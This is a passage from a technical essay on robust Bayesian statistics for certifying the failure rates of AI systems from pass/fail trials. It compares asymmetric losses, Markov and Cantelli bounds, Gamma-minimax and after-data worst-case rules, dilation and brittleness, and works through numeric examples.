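| Linear-exponential | c = 200 | 10.9% |
| Precautionary | Squared error divided by d | 0.30% |
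| Precautionary | Squared error divided by d² | 0.99% |

Most of these losses make the report more cautious, but how much depends almost entirely on the parameter setting. The linear-exponential loss is the least stable. Doubling c from 100 to 200 raises the report fiftyfold, to well above the 95% upper confidence bound of 2.95%. The posterior density falls roughly as exp(−109θ), so once c passes 109 the loss grows faster than the density shrinks. At c = 200 the report depends mainly on failure rates near 46%, although the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 40% is less than 1 in 10^20. An evaluator could use that report only if they completely trusted the far tail of the prior.

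The quantile loss is easier to interpret, since its setting is the ratio of the penalties for underestimation and overestimation, but it is still sensitive to the prior. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has the same mean, the 95% quantile after 100 clean trials is 1.5%, nearly three times the 0.53% in the table. Even at a ratio of 19 to 1, most of the original problem therefore remains, because the estimate depends on the shape of a prior that the evaluator knows only by its mean.

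Under the stronger precautionary loss, the evaluator reports 0.99%, which is the posterior mean they would have if one more trial were run and failed.

### Whether a tilted estimate hides a policy choice

A critic can object that an estimate should describe the system, and that whoever sets the policy should decide how cautious to be about errors. A tilted loss combines the two in one number. Gneiting quotes economists who similarly complain that users often assume a forecaster has reported a mean, when some forecasters have reported medians or other quantiles. Suppose an evaluator reports 0.53% and a company multiplies it by a million requests. The company will expect 5,300 failures, although the posterior mean implies about 900. If its risk team then adds a safety margin, the company will have adjusted for the same risk twice. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's screening example showed that a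 deliberately high rate can also make a later decision less cautious.

No loss function is neutral. Even an evaluator who uses squared error has decided how to trade one error against another, and that decision favours underestimates of rare events. Zellner argues in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* that a rational forecaster with an asymmetric loss will often produce biased forecasts, so bias alone is not evidence of a mistake.

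Leaving the loss function unstated can do more damage than making it asymmetric. One of Gneiting's simulations compared a forecaster who knew the true process behind a volatile asset price with a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Predicting the median minimises expected absolute error, and in a right-skewed distribution the median can be well below the mean. The same effect produces the 0.0005% in the table, even though the loss function used there penalises overestimates and underestimates equally.

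The reply refutes the claim that squared error is the objective choice, but it does not justify leaving the tilt undisclosed. Gneiting recommends announcing the loss in advance or naming the quantity wanted, such as a mean or a particular quantile. A safety evaluation would then report 0.53% as "the 95% posterior quantile under a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior" and give the mean of 0.09% beside it. The higher figure assumes that releasing an unsafe system does 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, and an evaluator cannot learn that ratio from test results.

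## Certifying that the rate is below a limit

A decision about releasing a system may require only knowing whether θ is below some limit u, not an estimate of θ. The evaluator then either certifies the system or declines to. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes such a rule for regulating AI deployments, under which a system is certified only if the exact upper confidence bound is no higher than the limit. In Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability before a statistical test checks the system against it. They found no such number in the EU AI Act, the US NIST framework or China's rules. Aviation limits the failure probability of a critical function such as flight control to one in a billion per working hour. Choosing u is a policy decision, and the calculations below take u as given.

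The simplest rule certifies only after a clean sheet. It produces a false certification when the sheet is clean and θ is above u.

### The worst case with a cap on the prior mean

A system with failure rate θ has probability (1 − θ)^n of showing no failures in n tests. Among rates above the limit u, this probability is largest just above u, so an evaluator with no prior knowledge can only say that an unsafe system passes with probability at most (1 − u)^n. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same reasoning for tasks with several steps, where the hardest unsafe case is the one most likely to show no failures.

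Now suppose that records from earlier models cap the prior mean at m, where m is below u. The bound that follows is a direct derivation, not a published theorem, so every step is shown. Under a prior π, the probability of a false certification is the average of

g(θ) = (1 − θ)^n if θ > u, and 0 otherwise.

1. If θ is above u, then (1 − θ)^n is below (1 − u)^n and θ/u is above 1. If θ is at or below u, then g(θ) is zero. So g(θ) ≤ (θ/u) · (1 − u)^n at every failure rate.
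2. The right-hand side is proportional to θ, so its average over the prior depends only on the prior mean. Since that mean is at most m, the probability of a false certification is at most (m/u) · (1 − u)^n.
3. No smaller bound holds for every prior in Γ. Take a rate u′ slightly above u, put probability m/u′ on it, and put the rest on zero. This prior has mean m and gives a false certification with probability (m/u′) · (1 − u′)^n, which comes as close to the bound as we like when u′ approaches u.

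The worst probability of a false certification is therefore

(m/u) · (1 − u)^n.

The factor m/u comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity with mean m can reach u. If more than a fraction m/u of systems failed at rate u or higher, those systems alone would push the mean above m. The factor (1 − u)^n is the usual bound without a prior. If m is at least u, the opponent can place essentially every system just above the limit, so the cap on the mean doesn't tighten that bound.

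To keep the worst probability at or below an allowed error ε, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln(m/(εu)) / (−ln(1 − u)).

Without a prior, the numerator is ln(1/ε). Subtracting one from the other gives the number of trials that the cap saves:

ln(u/m) / (−ln(1 − u)).

The table applies this to a limit of 0.1% and an allowed error of 5%.

| Cap on the prior mean | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system just above the limit passes | Chance that a system at half the limit passes |
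|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | 5% | 22% |
| 0.05% | 2,302 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 693 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.005% or lower | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The saving does not depend on ε, so it is a smaller share of the total when the evaluator wants a stronger guarantee. With a cap of 0.01%, the evaluator saves about 2,300 trials, provided a test without a prior would need at least that many. That is about three-quarters of the total at an allowed error of 5%, but only half at 1%, where the count falls from 4,603 to 2,302. For very strict limits, the test is impractical even with the cap. If aviation's limit of one in a billion applied to each trial, a prior mean of half the limit would reduce the requirement from 3.0 billion clean trials to 2.3 billion.

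In the running example, the evaluator has 100 clean trials and a prior mean capped at 1%. The lowest limit they can certify with an error of 5% solves (0.01/u) · (1 − u)^100 = 0.05, which gives 2.19%, compared with 2.95% without the cap. A cap of 2% would give 2.67%, and a cap of 0.5% would give 1.74%. Knowing that the mean is at most 1% does not help the evaluator certify a limit of 1%.

### A different question has a different worst prior

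With the same prior knowledge and the same failure-free trials, the squared-error rule estimated a failure rate of 0.09%, about one twenty-fourth of the lowest certifiable limit. The least favourable priors for the two problems are very different. For squared error, it was Beta(0.1, 9.9), which includes a few systems with high failure rates. The least favourable prior for false certification places unsafe systems just above the limit, where the trials are likely to miss them.

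An evaluator who used Beta(0.1, 9.9) to check the 2.19% limit would calculate a false-certification probability of about 0.3% instead of 5%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns against this mistake. No prior is the worst for every quantity, and using the worst prior for one quantity to bound another always makes the bound too optimistic.

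The warning also applies to the phrase "5% error". The bound covers the joint probability that a system is above the limit and passes the test, not the probability that a system is above the limit given that it has passed. JCGM (2012), the guide to conformity assessment from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, calls the first the "global consumer's risk" and the second the "specific consumer's risk". In one of its examples, 10% of the resistors a factory makes are out of tolerance. About 84 of every 100 resistors pass inspection, and one of those is out of tolerance. The joint probability is 1%, and the share of accepted resistors that are out of tolerance is 1/84, or 1.2%.

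The two figures are close there because most resistors pass, but they can differ more after a demanding test. With a limit of 0.1%, a cap of 0.05% and 2,302 trials, the worst prior divides systems equally between those that never fail and those just above the limit. Of 100 such systems, 50 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones pass. The joint probability of being unsafe and passing is 5%, as promised, but 5 of the 55 certified systems, or 9%, are unsafe. Finding the largest possible share of certified systems that are unsafe is a separate problem with its own worst prior.

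### What the evaluator gives up for the saved trials

The third column of the table shows that a shorter test gives unsafe systems a better chance of passing. Without a prior, the evaluator can promise that any unsafe system has at most a 5% chance of passing. With a cap of 0.01% and 693 trials, a system just above the limit passes half the time. The overall guarantee still holds because at most one system in ten can be above the limit, but it offers little assurance to someone about to use one of those systems.

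The guarantee also depends on the cap, because the worst probability is proportional to m. If the evaluator assumes 0.01% and the true prior mean is 0.05%, the worst probability after 693 trials is 25%. With a cap of 0.005% or lower, the evaluator can certify without running any trials, since Markov's inequality alone keeps the share of unsafe systems at or below 5%. The certificate then contains no information about the particular system. An evaluator could reasonably limit how far the records can reduce testing, for example by requiring that any unsafe system have at most a 10% chance of passing, regardless of the records. For a limit of 0.1%, this requires at least 2,302 trials.

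Repeated certification also weakens the guarantee, because each time a developer changes a system and resubmits it, an unsafe version gets another chance to pass. deVadoss shows that running the same test afresh each time does not control the chance that an unsafe version passes somewhere in the series. If ten versions had failure rates at the limit and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed.

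deVadoss compares two ways of budgeting the error. One is to halve the allowance at each submission, which keeps the total probability of any false certification within the original figure. With a limit of 0.1%, each halving adds about 693 clean trials to the next test, with or without a cap on the prior mean. If the number of trials is fixed instead, the allowance eventually becomes so small that even a clean sheet cannot earn a certificate. The other method, called alpha-investing, restores some of the allowance after each certification. It gives up control over the chance of any false certification and instead limits, roughly, the share of certifications that are false. deVadoss suggests that regulators may care more about this share.

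### Adding a cap on the variance

A cap on the spread of the prior can shorten the test further. Suppose the variance is at most v, in addition to the cap m on the mean. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, start from Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. It limits the prior probability of rates at or above u to

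v / (v + (u − m)²).

Every system above u passes with probability below (1 − u)^n, so the probability of a false certification is at most

(1 − u)^n · v / (v + (u − m)²).

A prior with a lower mean only reduces this figure, so the formula covers every mean up to m.

To see when the bound is exact, we need the prior that attains Cantelli's inequality. Roos and colleagues give it as a distribution on two points, u and m − v/(u − m). The lower point must be a possible failure rate, so it cannot be negative, and this requires

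v ≤ m(u − m).

When this condition holds, the two-point prior belongs to Γ. Moving its upper point slightly above u makes the false-certification probability approach the bound, so no smaller bound is possible. When v = m(u − m), the lower point is zero and Cantelli's bound equals Markov's bound, m/u. For any larger cap on the variance, Cantelli's bound is above m/u, and Markov's bound is exact because its worst prior has variance m(u − m), which is within the cap. A cap on the standard deviation therefore improves on Markov's bound only if it is below √(m(u − m)).

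With a limit of 0.1% and a mean of at most 0.05%, this threshold is 0.05%. If the standard deviation is at most 0.025%, at most a fifth of systems can be above the limit, and the evaluator needs 1,386 clean trials instead of 2,302. If the standard deviation is at most 0.01%, at most 3.8% of systems can be above the limit, and the evaluator needs no trials to meet the 5% standard. In the running example, capping the standard deviation at 1% lowers the certifiable limit only from 2.19% to 2.14%, and capping it at 0.5% lowers the limit to 1.77%. As in estimation, records of a few dozen earlier models can hardly justify caps this tight.

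Roos and colleagues prefer to measure spread by the mean absolute deviation d, the average distance from the mean, because outliers affect it less than they affect the variance. If d is small enough, the share of systems above the limit is at most d/(2(u − m)). With the same limit and mean, d = 0.02% again gives a bound of one-fifth and a requirement of 1,386 trials. Once d exceeds 2m(u − m)/u, more spread lowers the bound, because some systems must then have rates far above the limit and fewer can have rates just above it.

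### Costs for false certification and needless delay

An evaluator can keep the probability of false certification small by certifying almost nothing, so needless delay also has to be considered. This occurs when a system's failure rate is below the limit but the system is not certified. In the resistor example, the factory reduced the share of bad resistors among those it shipped from 10% to about 1%, but rejected 7 of every 90 good ones. JCGM notes that tightening the acceptance limits to reduce one kind of error always increases the other. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) calculates both risks for pass/fail sampling, where a production process conforms if its share of defective items is no higher than a limit.

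In a Gamma-minimax version of the problem, the evaluator chooses between two actions after each possible test result. Let A be the cost of certifying a system above the limit and D the cost of declining one at or below it. Correct decisions cost nothing. The Bayes risk of a rule is then

A · P(certify and θ > u) + D · P(decline and θ ≤ u).

Declining every system has a worst Bayes risk of D, which occurs when no system is above the limit. A rule is worth using only if its worst Bayes risk is lower, so its worst probability of false certification must be below D/A. Allowing a 5% probability of false certification can therefore make sense only if false certification is less than 20 times as bad as needless delay. If it is 100 times as bad, the allowed probability must be below 1%.

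The next table compares several rules at that ratio, for a limit of 0.1% and a prior mean of at most 0.05%. The worst priors come from the same straight-line check as before. The figures and the bounds above are all calculated directly.

| Rule | Worst prior | Largest Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certify without testing | Half never fail, half just above the limit | 50D |
| Certify after 2,302 clean trials | Half never fail, half just above the limit | 5.0D |
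| Certify after 2,995 clean trials | Half never fail, half just above the limit | 2.5D |
| Decline every system | No system above the limit | 1.0D |
| Certify after 4,500 clean trials | Every system fails 0.05% of the time | 0.89D |
| Certify after at most three failures in 10,000 trials | Every system fails 0.05% of the time | 0.74D |

By this criterion, both tests that meet the 5% standard are worse than declining every system. The 4,500-trial test is only slightly better, because a system with half the permitted failure rate passes it 11% of the time. Once the test is long enough to make false certification rare, the opponent does best by choosing a prior in Γ weighted toward acceptable systems that fail occasionally.

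Allowing a few failures reduces this kind of delay. The earlier derivation still works if we replace (1 − u)^n with the probability that a system at the limit fails at most k times, since the probability of at most k failures also falls as θ rises. With a limit of 0.1%, a cap of 0.05% and a 5% error, allowing one failure raises the required number of trials from 2,302 to 3,889, and a system at half the limit then passes 42% of the time instead of 32%. The table does not account for the extra trials the evaluator must run.

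Kaur uses the same two losses but a single prior. The evaluator certifies when the expected loss from certifying is no higher than the expected loss from delay. If the failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, and the loss from an unsafe release is 100 times the loss from a delay, certification takes 9,204 trials without a failure. A system with the acceptable rate of 0.05% would complete that many without a failure only 1% of the time. The calculation is correct about how strong the evidence from a failure-free run must be, but an evaluator who insisted on such a run would almost never certify a system with the acceptable rate.

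Statisticians have used the Gamma-minimax rule to choose between actions since at least *Γ-Minimax Selection Procedures in Treatments Versus Control Problems*, and Krumbholz proposed it for industrial sampling inspection in 1982. *An Algorithm for Calculating Γ-Minimax Decision Rules Under Generalized Moment Conditions* (Fandom Noubiap and Seidel, 2001) extended the inspection problem to general moment constraints. In its cost model, each inspected item has a cost, and the loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true defect rate and a break-even rate. A wrong decision near the limit therefore adds little loss, whereas under the fixed costs A and D, a wrong decision has the same loss at a rate just above u as at a rate of 50%.

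In one of their examples, the break-even defect rate is 5% and the inspector measures a continuous quality of each item. Without prior knowledge, the best plan is to inspect 17 items. When the inspector knows the first two moments of a fairly concentrated prior, the best plan is to accept the batch without inspection if the prior is centred on a defect rate of about 4% or less, and to reject it without inspection if the prior is centred on 6% or more. Inspection is worth its cost only between these values. Skipping inspection can be sensible for a factory that handles thousands of batches, because the losses average out and later complaints would reveal a mistaken prior. An evaluator of a dangerous AI capability may have neither safeguard, which is a reason to set a minimum number of trials even where the Gamma-minimax rule would require none.

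## Taking the worst case after the results are in

Once an evaluator has seen 100 clean trials, the estimates planned for one failure or for fifty no longer matter. The ordinary Gamma-minimax rule still depends on them, because its opponent picks one prior for the whole list of possible results. An after-data worst case drops this link between results. The evaluator updates every prior in Γ on the result that occurred, and then looks for the estimate d that makes

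max over π in Γ of E_π[L(θ, d) | x]

as small as possible, where E_π[ · | x] is the average over the posterior that comes from π. This criterion is conditional Gamma-minimax. Betrò and Ruggeri gave a test for its solutions in 1992, which Mȩczarski (1993), in *Stability and Conditional Γ-Minimaxity in Bayesian Inference*, restates. Take the priors in Γ that are worst for a given estimate. If the best report is at or below the estimate under one of them, and at or above it under one of them, the estimate is conditional Gamma-minimax. Moving it in either direction would increase the expected loss under one of these priors.

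A second version uses regret, which is the extra expected loss from reporting d instead of the best report under the same prior. With squared-error loss, the regret is (posterior mean − d)², so the evaluator minimizes the largest regret by reporting the midpoint between the lowest and highest posterior means that Γ allows. Jafari Jozani and Jafari Tabrizi (2013), in *Intrinsic posterior regret gamma-minimax estimation for the exponential family of distributions*, credit this result to papers by Berger in 1994 and by Rios Insua and colleagues in 1995.

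### A clean sheet when only the mean is known

After n clean trials the posterior mean is

E[θ(1 − θ)^n] / E[(1 − θ)^n],

where E is the average over the prior. As θ rises, (1 − θ)^n falls. When two quantities move in opposite directions, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages, so E[θ(1 − θ)^n] ≤ μ · E[(1 − θ)^n]. The posterior mean therefore cannot exceed the prior mean μ. It equals μ when every system fails at exactly that rate, because the evaluator then has nothing to learn from the trials. At the other extreme, if a share μ of systems always fail and the rest never do, a single pass proves that the system never fails and the posterior mean is zero.

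The range is therefore 0 to μ after any number of clean trials. With a prior mean of 1%, the regret version gives an estimate of 0.50%, more than five times the 0.09% from the before-data rule. The range and the estimate are the same if the evaluator knows only that the prior mean is at most 1%.

The conditional Gamma-minimax estimate is harder to compute because the opponent now also gains from posterior variance. For 100 clean trials, the estimate is 0.42%. Under the worst prior, 36% of systems never fail and 64% fail 1.56% of the time. The posterior mean for this prior is also 0.42%, so the estimate passes Betrò and Ruggeri's test. After 1,000 clean trials, the estimate rises slightly to 0.50%, even though the added results are all good. The opponent now does best by moving the faulty systems very close to a 1% failure rate, where they can still have about half the posterior probability.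 The worst expected loss nevertheless falls from 0.000048 to 0.000025.

The figure also depends on the loss. Jafari Jozani and Jafari Tabrizi measure error by the difference between the outcome distributions that the true and reported values imply. For pass/fail trials, this is n times the entropy loss from the comparison of loss functions above, and the regret version gives 0.37% instead of 0.50%. In other problems, the conditional estimate is above the midpoint. One of Mȩczarski's examples uses the Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare failures, with a gamma prior whose shape parameter can vary over an interval. If the interval is at least one unit wide, the conditional estimate adds half an imaginary failure to the midpoint formula, because the priors with higher means also leave more posterior variance.

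Assuming a shape for the prior narrows the range. Among Beta priors with a mean of 1% and a weight of between 10 and 1,000 imaginary trials, the posterior mean after 100 trials without a failure runs from 0.09% to 0.91%, and the midpoint is still 0.50%.

### Adding a known variance

Fixing the prior variance v as well removes the prior under which all systems are identical. One would expect clean trials to lower the highest posterior mean now, but after the first trial they don't. After any number of clean trials it is

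c = μ − v/(1 − μ).

A prior reaches this value if it puts probability on only two failure rates, c and 1, with weights that give a mean of μ. Its variance is (μ − c)(1 − μ), which equals v. A system that always fails cannot pass a test, so one pass leaves all the probability on c, and later passes change nothing.

To see that no prior can exceed it, compare two functions of θ:

f(θ) = (θ − c)(1 − θ)^n and q(θ) = (1 − c)^(n − 1) · (θ − c)(1 − θ).

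Their difference is

q(θ) − f(θ) = (θ − c)(1 − θ) · [(1 − c)^(n − 1) − (1 − θ)^(n − 1)].

θ − c and the square bracket are both at least zero when θ is above c and both at most zero when θ is below c, so q is never below f. Since q is quadratic, its average depends only on the prior's mean and variance. The average of (θ − c)(1 − θ) is μ(1 − μ) − v − c(1 − μ), which is zero by the definition of c. The average of f is therefore at most zero under every prior in Γ, so E[θ(1 − θ)^n] ≤ c · E[(1 − θ)^n]. Dividing by E[(1 − θ)^n] shows that the posterior mean is at most c.

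With one trial, f and q are the same function, so every prior in Γ gives a posterior mean of c after a pass. This agrees with the earlier result that two moments determine the estimate from a single trial. Further clean trials lower the bottom of the range of posterior means and leave the top unchanged. The lowest posterior mean comes from a prior that puts all its probability on zero and (v + μ²)/μ.

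| Prior knowledge (mean 1%) | Before-data estimate after 100 clean trials | Range of posterior means | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.09% | 0% to 1.00% | 0.50% |
| Standard deviation 1% | 0.49% | 0.23% to 0.99% | 0.61% |
| Standard deviation 3% | 0.09% | nearly 0% to 0.91% | 0.45% |
| Standard deviation 5% | 0.03% | nearly 0% to 0.75% | 0.37% |

Across the last three rows, knowing the variance changes the before-data estimate sixteenfold but the midpoint by less than a factor of two. If the variance is only capped, the upper end goes back to 1%, because Γ then includes the prior with no spread. Only a minimum spread lowers the upper end, and even a standard deviation of exactly 5% lowers it by just a quarter.

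An evaluator may find this too cautious. If every system fails 1% of the time, 1,000 trials have a 0.004% chance of producing no failures. After such a result most people would abandon that prior, but the criterion keeps it because it ignores how well each prior predicted the data. The opposite policy is to keep only the prior that made the result most probable. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) traces this policy to Good and to Gilboa and Schmeidler, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to update a set of priors. The policy does not help here. Among priors with a mean of 1%, the one in which 1% of systems always fail and the rest never do gives the highest probability of no failures, 99%, and its posterior mean is then zero. Knowing the mean does not exclude the prior in which every system fails 1% of the time, but a statement that some share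 of systems almost never fail would.

### One failure can widen the range to almost everything

The after-data approach has a more serious problem when a test produces both passes and failures. A mixed record rules out systems that never fail and systems that always fail, so both kinds drop out of the posterior. The opponent can therefore put most of the prior probability on them to meet the constraint on the mean, and place the small remainder anywhere else.

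Suppose that 0.1% of systems fail 90% of the time, 0.91% always fail, and the rest never fail. The prior mean is 1%. After one failure in 100 trials, only the first group remains possible, so the posterior mean is 90%. A similar prior can produce any posterior mean strictly between 0 and 1. Posterior means can therefore range from just above 0% to just below 100%, and both after-data rules give an estimate of 50%, compared with 1.00% from the before-data rule.

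Here the opponent relies on a prior under which the result was extremely unlikely. A system with a 90% failure rate has a probability of about 10^(−97) of passing 99 trials out of 100. Knowing the prior's variance limits how high the opponent can push the posterior mean. With a standard deviation of 3%, the highest posterior mean after one failure in 100 trials is 10%, reached with a prior in which 90% of systems never fail and 10% fail a tenth of the time.

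When every possible result widens the range, statisticians call the effect dilation. This happens to the failure rate when only its mean is known. Before the test, its expected value is exactly 1%. Afterwards, the expected value could be anywhere from 0% to 1% if all trials pass, from 1% to 100% if all fail, and nearly anywhere from 0% to 100% otherwise. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, repeat a simpler example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. After the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss landed.

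Grünwald and Halpern say of Walley's example that dilation can be reasonable because the observer does not know what the first toss implies about the second. In the failure-rate problem, by contrast, the binomial model specifies the probability of the data at each failure rate. The widening occurs only because fixing the prior's mean constrains its shape so little.

### What clean trials still show

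Clean trials can lower the probability that the failure rate is above a limit higher than μ, even though they cannot lower the highest posterior mean below μ. Suppose the prior mean is at most m and the limit u is above m. The opponent can no longer give every system the same failure rate above u, because the prior mean would then be above m. Some systems must have rates below u, and these are more likely to pass the test.

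If n is at most 1/m, the worst prior puts the safe systems at zero and the unsafe ones just above u. After a clean sheet, the worst posterior odds that θ is above u are

m/(u − m) · (1 − u)^n.

In a longer test, the opponent does slightly better by giving the safe systems a positive failure rate, a = (nm − 1)/(n − 1), which makes their clean record less likely too. The odds are then

(m − a)/(u − m) · ((1 − u)/(1 − a))^n.

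The next table uses a limit of 0.1% and a prior mean of at most 0.05%.

| Clean trials | Largest posterior probability that θ is above 0.1% | Largest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 48% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 0.05% |
| 2,302 | 9% | 0.05% |
| 4,500 | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The probability falls a thousandfold while the largest mean stays at 0.05%. The two columns have different worst priors, and the one that gives this mean puts no probability on systems above the limit.

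After 2,302 clean trials, up to 9% of the systems that pass can be unsafe. Lowering that share to 5% takes about 3,050 clean trials, slightly more than the 2,995 required without any prior knowledge. The test without a prior needs fewer trials because it limits the chance that an unsafe system passes, which is easier to guarantee than a limit on the share of passing systems that are unsafe.

In the running example, the prior mean is at most 1% and all 100 trials are clean. The evaluator can then report that, for every prior in Γ, the posterior probability of a failure rate above 2.5% is at most 5%. For a limit of 1% or lower, the worst-case posterior probability of exceeding the limit stays at 100% after any number of clean trials, because the opponent can choose a prior that places nearly every system just above the limit.

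### Two games with different opponents

Under a single prior, the best plan made before seeing the data matches the best choice made afterwards, because minimising the Bayes risk means minimising the posterior expected loss separately for each result. With a set of priors, the two can differ. An evaluator who plans to report 0.09% if a test shows no failures, then sees that result and recalculates the worst case, will want to report 0.42%. Grünwald and Halpern call this time inconsistency and cite Seidenfeld (2004), *A Contrast Between two Decision Rules*, among earlier work on it.

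They explain it as two games against a bookie, who chooses a distribution from the set before anyone sees the data in one game and afterwards in the other. In their example, a forecaster predicts whether Y will be 0 or 1 and loses one point for a mistake. Y equals 1 with probability 2/3. The forecaster first sees a signal X, but knows nothing about how X relates to Y. If the bookie must choose first, the best plan is to predict 1 every time, which loses 1/3 on average. If the bookie chooses after seeing X, he can pick a distribution in which that signal makes either value of Y certain, so the forecaster does best to toss a fair coin, which loses 1/2 on average. This is true whatever X turns out to be, so the forecaster knows in advance that seeing X will change the best plan from predicting 1 to tossing a coin.

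In the failure-rate problem, the before-data opponent has to use the same prior whether the test finds zero, one or fifty failures. A prior that makes the zero-failure estimate badly wrong may make the estimates for other results easy to get right. The after-data opponent can choose a different prior for each result, so it doesn't face this trade-off.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, a longer treatment by Grünwald and Halpern (2014), gives a condition, called rectangularity, under which the two games have the same solution. A set is rectangular if combining any distribution of results it allows with any posterior it allows for each result always gives a member of the set. The set of priors with a known mean is not rectangular, because posteriors taken from different priors need not combine into any prior with that mean.

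Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, uses the same idea to show what the after-data criterion adds. Choosing the worst prior after each result is equivalent to choosing one worst prior in advance from a larger set that contains all these combinations. The larger set can include beliefs that the decision-maker explicitly ruled out.

A single pass/fail trial with a prior mean of 1% shows the effect. Every prior in Γ gives the trial a 1% chance of failure. The posterior mean can range from 0% to 1% after a pass and from 1% to 100% after a failure. Choosing the highest value after each result gives an overall mean of 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.99%, and choosing the lowest gives 0.01%. The evaluator therefore guards against means from 0.01% to 1.99%, despite having specified a mean of exactly 1%.

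Lim's example is a policy whose average effect is known to be zero. It is tested in a population that may differ from the one where it will apply. Before the data arrive, the worst expected loss from always approving the policy is zero. Under the after-data criterion, it is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the data correctly identify the effect in the test population. More accurate data make always approving look worse on average, with the loss rising from 0 when the data are useless (p = 1/2) to 1 when they are perfect (p = 1).

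### Which worst case an evaluator should use

Lim concludes that the after-data criterion is suitable only when the priors differ about matters that the data carry no information about, with no restrictions there that tie one possibility to another. Giacomini and colleagues work with models of this kind, using one prior for everything that can be learned from the data and a set of priors for the rest, so every prior predicts the data equally well. They find the after-data problem much easier to solve in that setting.

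Each failure rate gives a different chance of passing a trial, so the data carry information about all of them, and only a set with a single prior would meet Lim's condition. Lim's theorem also assumes that all priors in the set assign the same probabilities to the data. Priors with a mean of 1% do this for one trial but not for 100, where the probability of seeing no failures ranges from 36.6% to 99%. The theorem therefore does not cover the running example, though the objection behind it still applies.

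Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, gives a simpler objection. With no prior knowledge, updating every prior leaves the decision-maker as ignorant as before, so the after-data rule gives the same estimate whatever the data. For a failure rate under squared error, that estimate is 50%. Its worst-case risk is 1/4, which is 121 times the risk of the ordinary minimax rule for 100 trials.

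Knowing the prior mean barely helps when the test record contains both successes and failures. Suppose an evaluator uses the midpoint rule for all results and every system fails 1% of the time. A 100-trial test then produces at least one failure 63% of the time, and in those cases the evaluator reports a failure rate of about 50%. The rule's Bayes risk is 0.152, about 1,900 times the Gamma-minimax value. An evaluator who judged every option by its worst case after the data might refuse a free test, because the worst expected loss is 0.0099 with no test and a report of 1%, but close to 0.25 after a mixed record.

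One argument for the after-data criterion is that the evaluator judges an estimate only by the result that occurred, so good estimates after other results cannot make up for a poor one after a test with no failures. Despite the objection, Augustin lists other points in favour of updating every prior. It follows from Walley's general axioms of coherence, it makes conflicts between the prior knowledge and the data visible, and the updated set can serve as the starting point for the next batch of tests.

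Grünwald and Halpern argue that the choice depends on which opponent the decision-maker has reason to fear. An AI system's failure rate does not depend on the test results, which favours the before-data game. But a prior also describes the evaluator's ignorance, and a sceptical reader of the test report can propose a different prior for each result. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, compare the two criteria for policy choices based on imperfect evidence. They find that the criteria generally lead to different choices, and do not recommend one over the other.

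For 100 trials, a workable compromise is for the evaluator to commit in advance to reporting 0.42% after no failures and (x + 0.1)/110 after any failures. Over priors with a mean of 1%, the largest Bayes risk of this rule is 0.000099, compared with 0.000082 for the Gamma-minimax rule and 0.000099 for the observed share x/n. The compromise therefore raises the Gamma-minimax estimate after no failures almost fivefold, while increasing the worst-case Bayes risk by about 21%. It solves neither game, but it avoids the 50% estimate after a single failure and is only slightly worse by the before-data standard.

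Seidenfeld's paper compares worst-case choice with E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Under squared error, E-admissibility would permit every estimate from 0% to 1% after 100 clean trials, so it gives no basis for choosing between 0.09% and 0.42%. An evaluator who reports the whole range leaves that choice to whoever has to act on the report.

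### Brittleness and continuous data

The theorems in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) appear to make the situation much worse. They show that two analysts with almost identical models can see the same data, in any quantity, and reach opposite conclusions. The paper uses "brittleness" to mean this extreme sensitivity of posterior conclusions to slight changes in the prior and the model.

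The theorems concern an unknown distribution over a continuous range, such as all numbers between 0 and 1, from which the analyst has very precisely measured observations. One theorem allows small changes to the model. Another fixes the prior distribution of finitely many averages, such as the mean and variance of the unknown distribution, and leaves everything else free. In both cases, under weak conditions, the possible posterior expected values of the quantity of interest cover the entire range of values it could logically take. In one example, the analyst wants to estimate the mean of the unknown distribution and gives it a uniform prior. Its expected value is 1/2 before the data, but after one observation measured to within a billionth, the highest possible posterior expected value is at least 0.99.

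Suppose the observation is 0.5. An opponent alters the analyst's model by reducing the probability density to almost zero in a tiny interval around 0.5, except in versions of the model where the mean is close to 1. The interval is so narrow that the altered model is almost indistinguishable from the original overall. But an observation in that interval is now nearly impossible unless the mean is close to 1, so the posterior concentrates on means close to 1.

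Owhadi and colleagues also show the drawback of forbidding such priors. They require every version of the model to give the observed data a probability within a factor of α of a reference value. In their example, the prior probability of an event can be at most 1/2. At α = 1 the upper bound on its posterior probability is also 1/2, but the analyst learns nothing from the data. The bound rises to 0.8 at α = 2 and 0.99 at α = 10, because the variation that lets the analyst learn from the data also lets the opponent exploit them.

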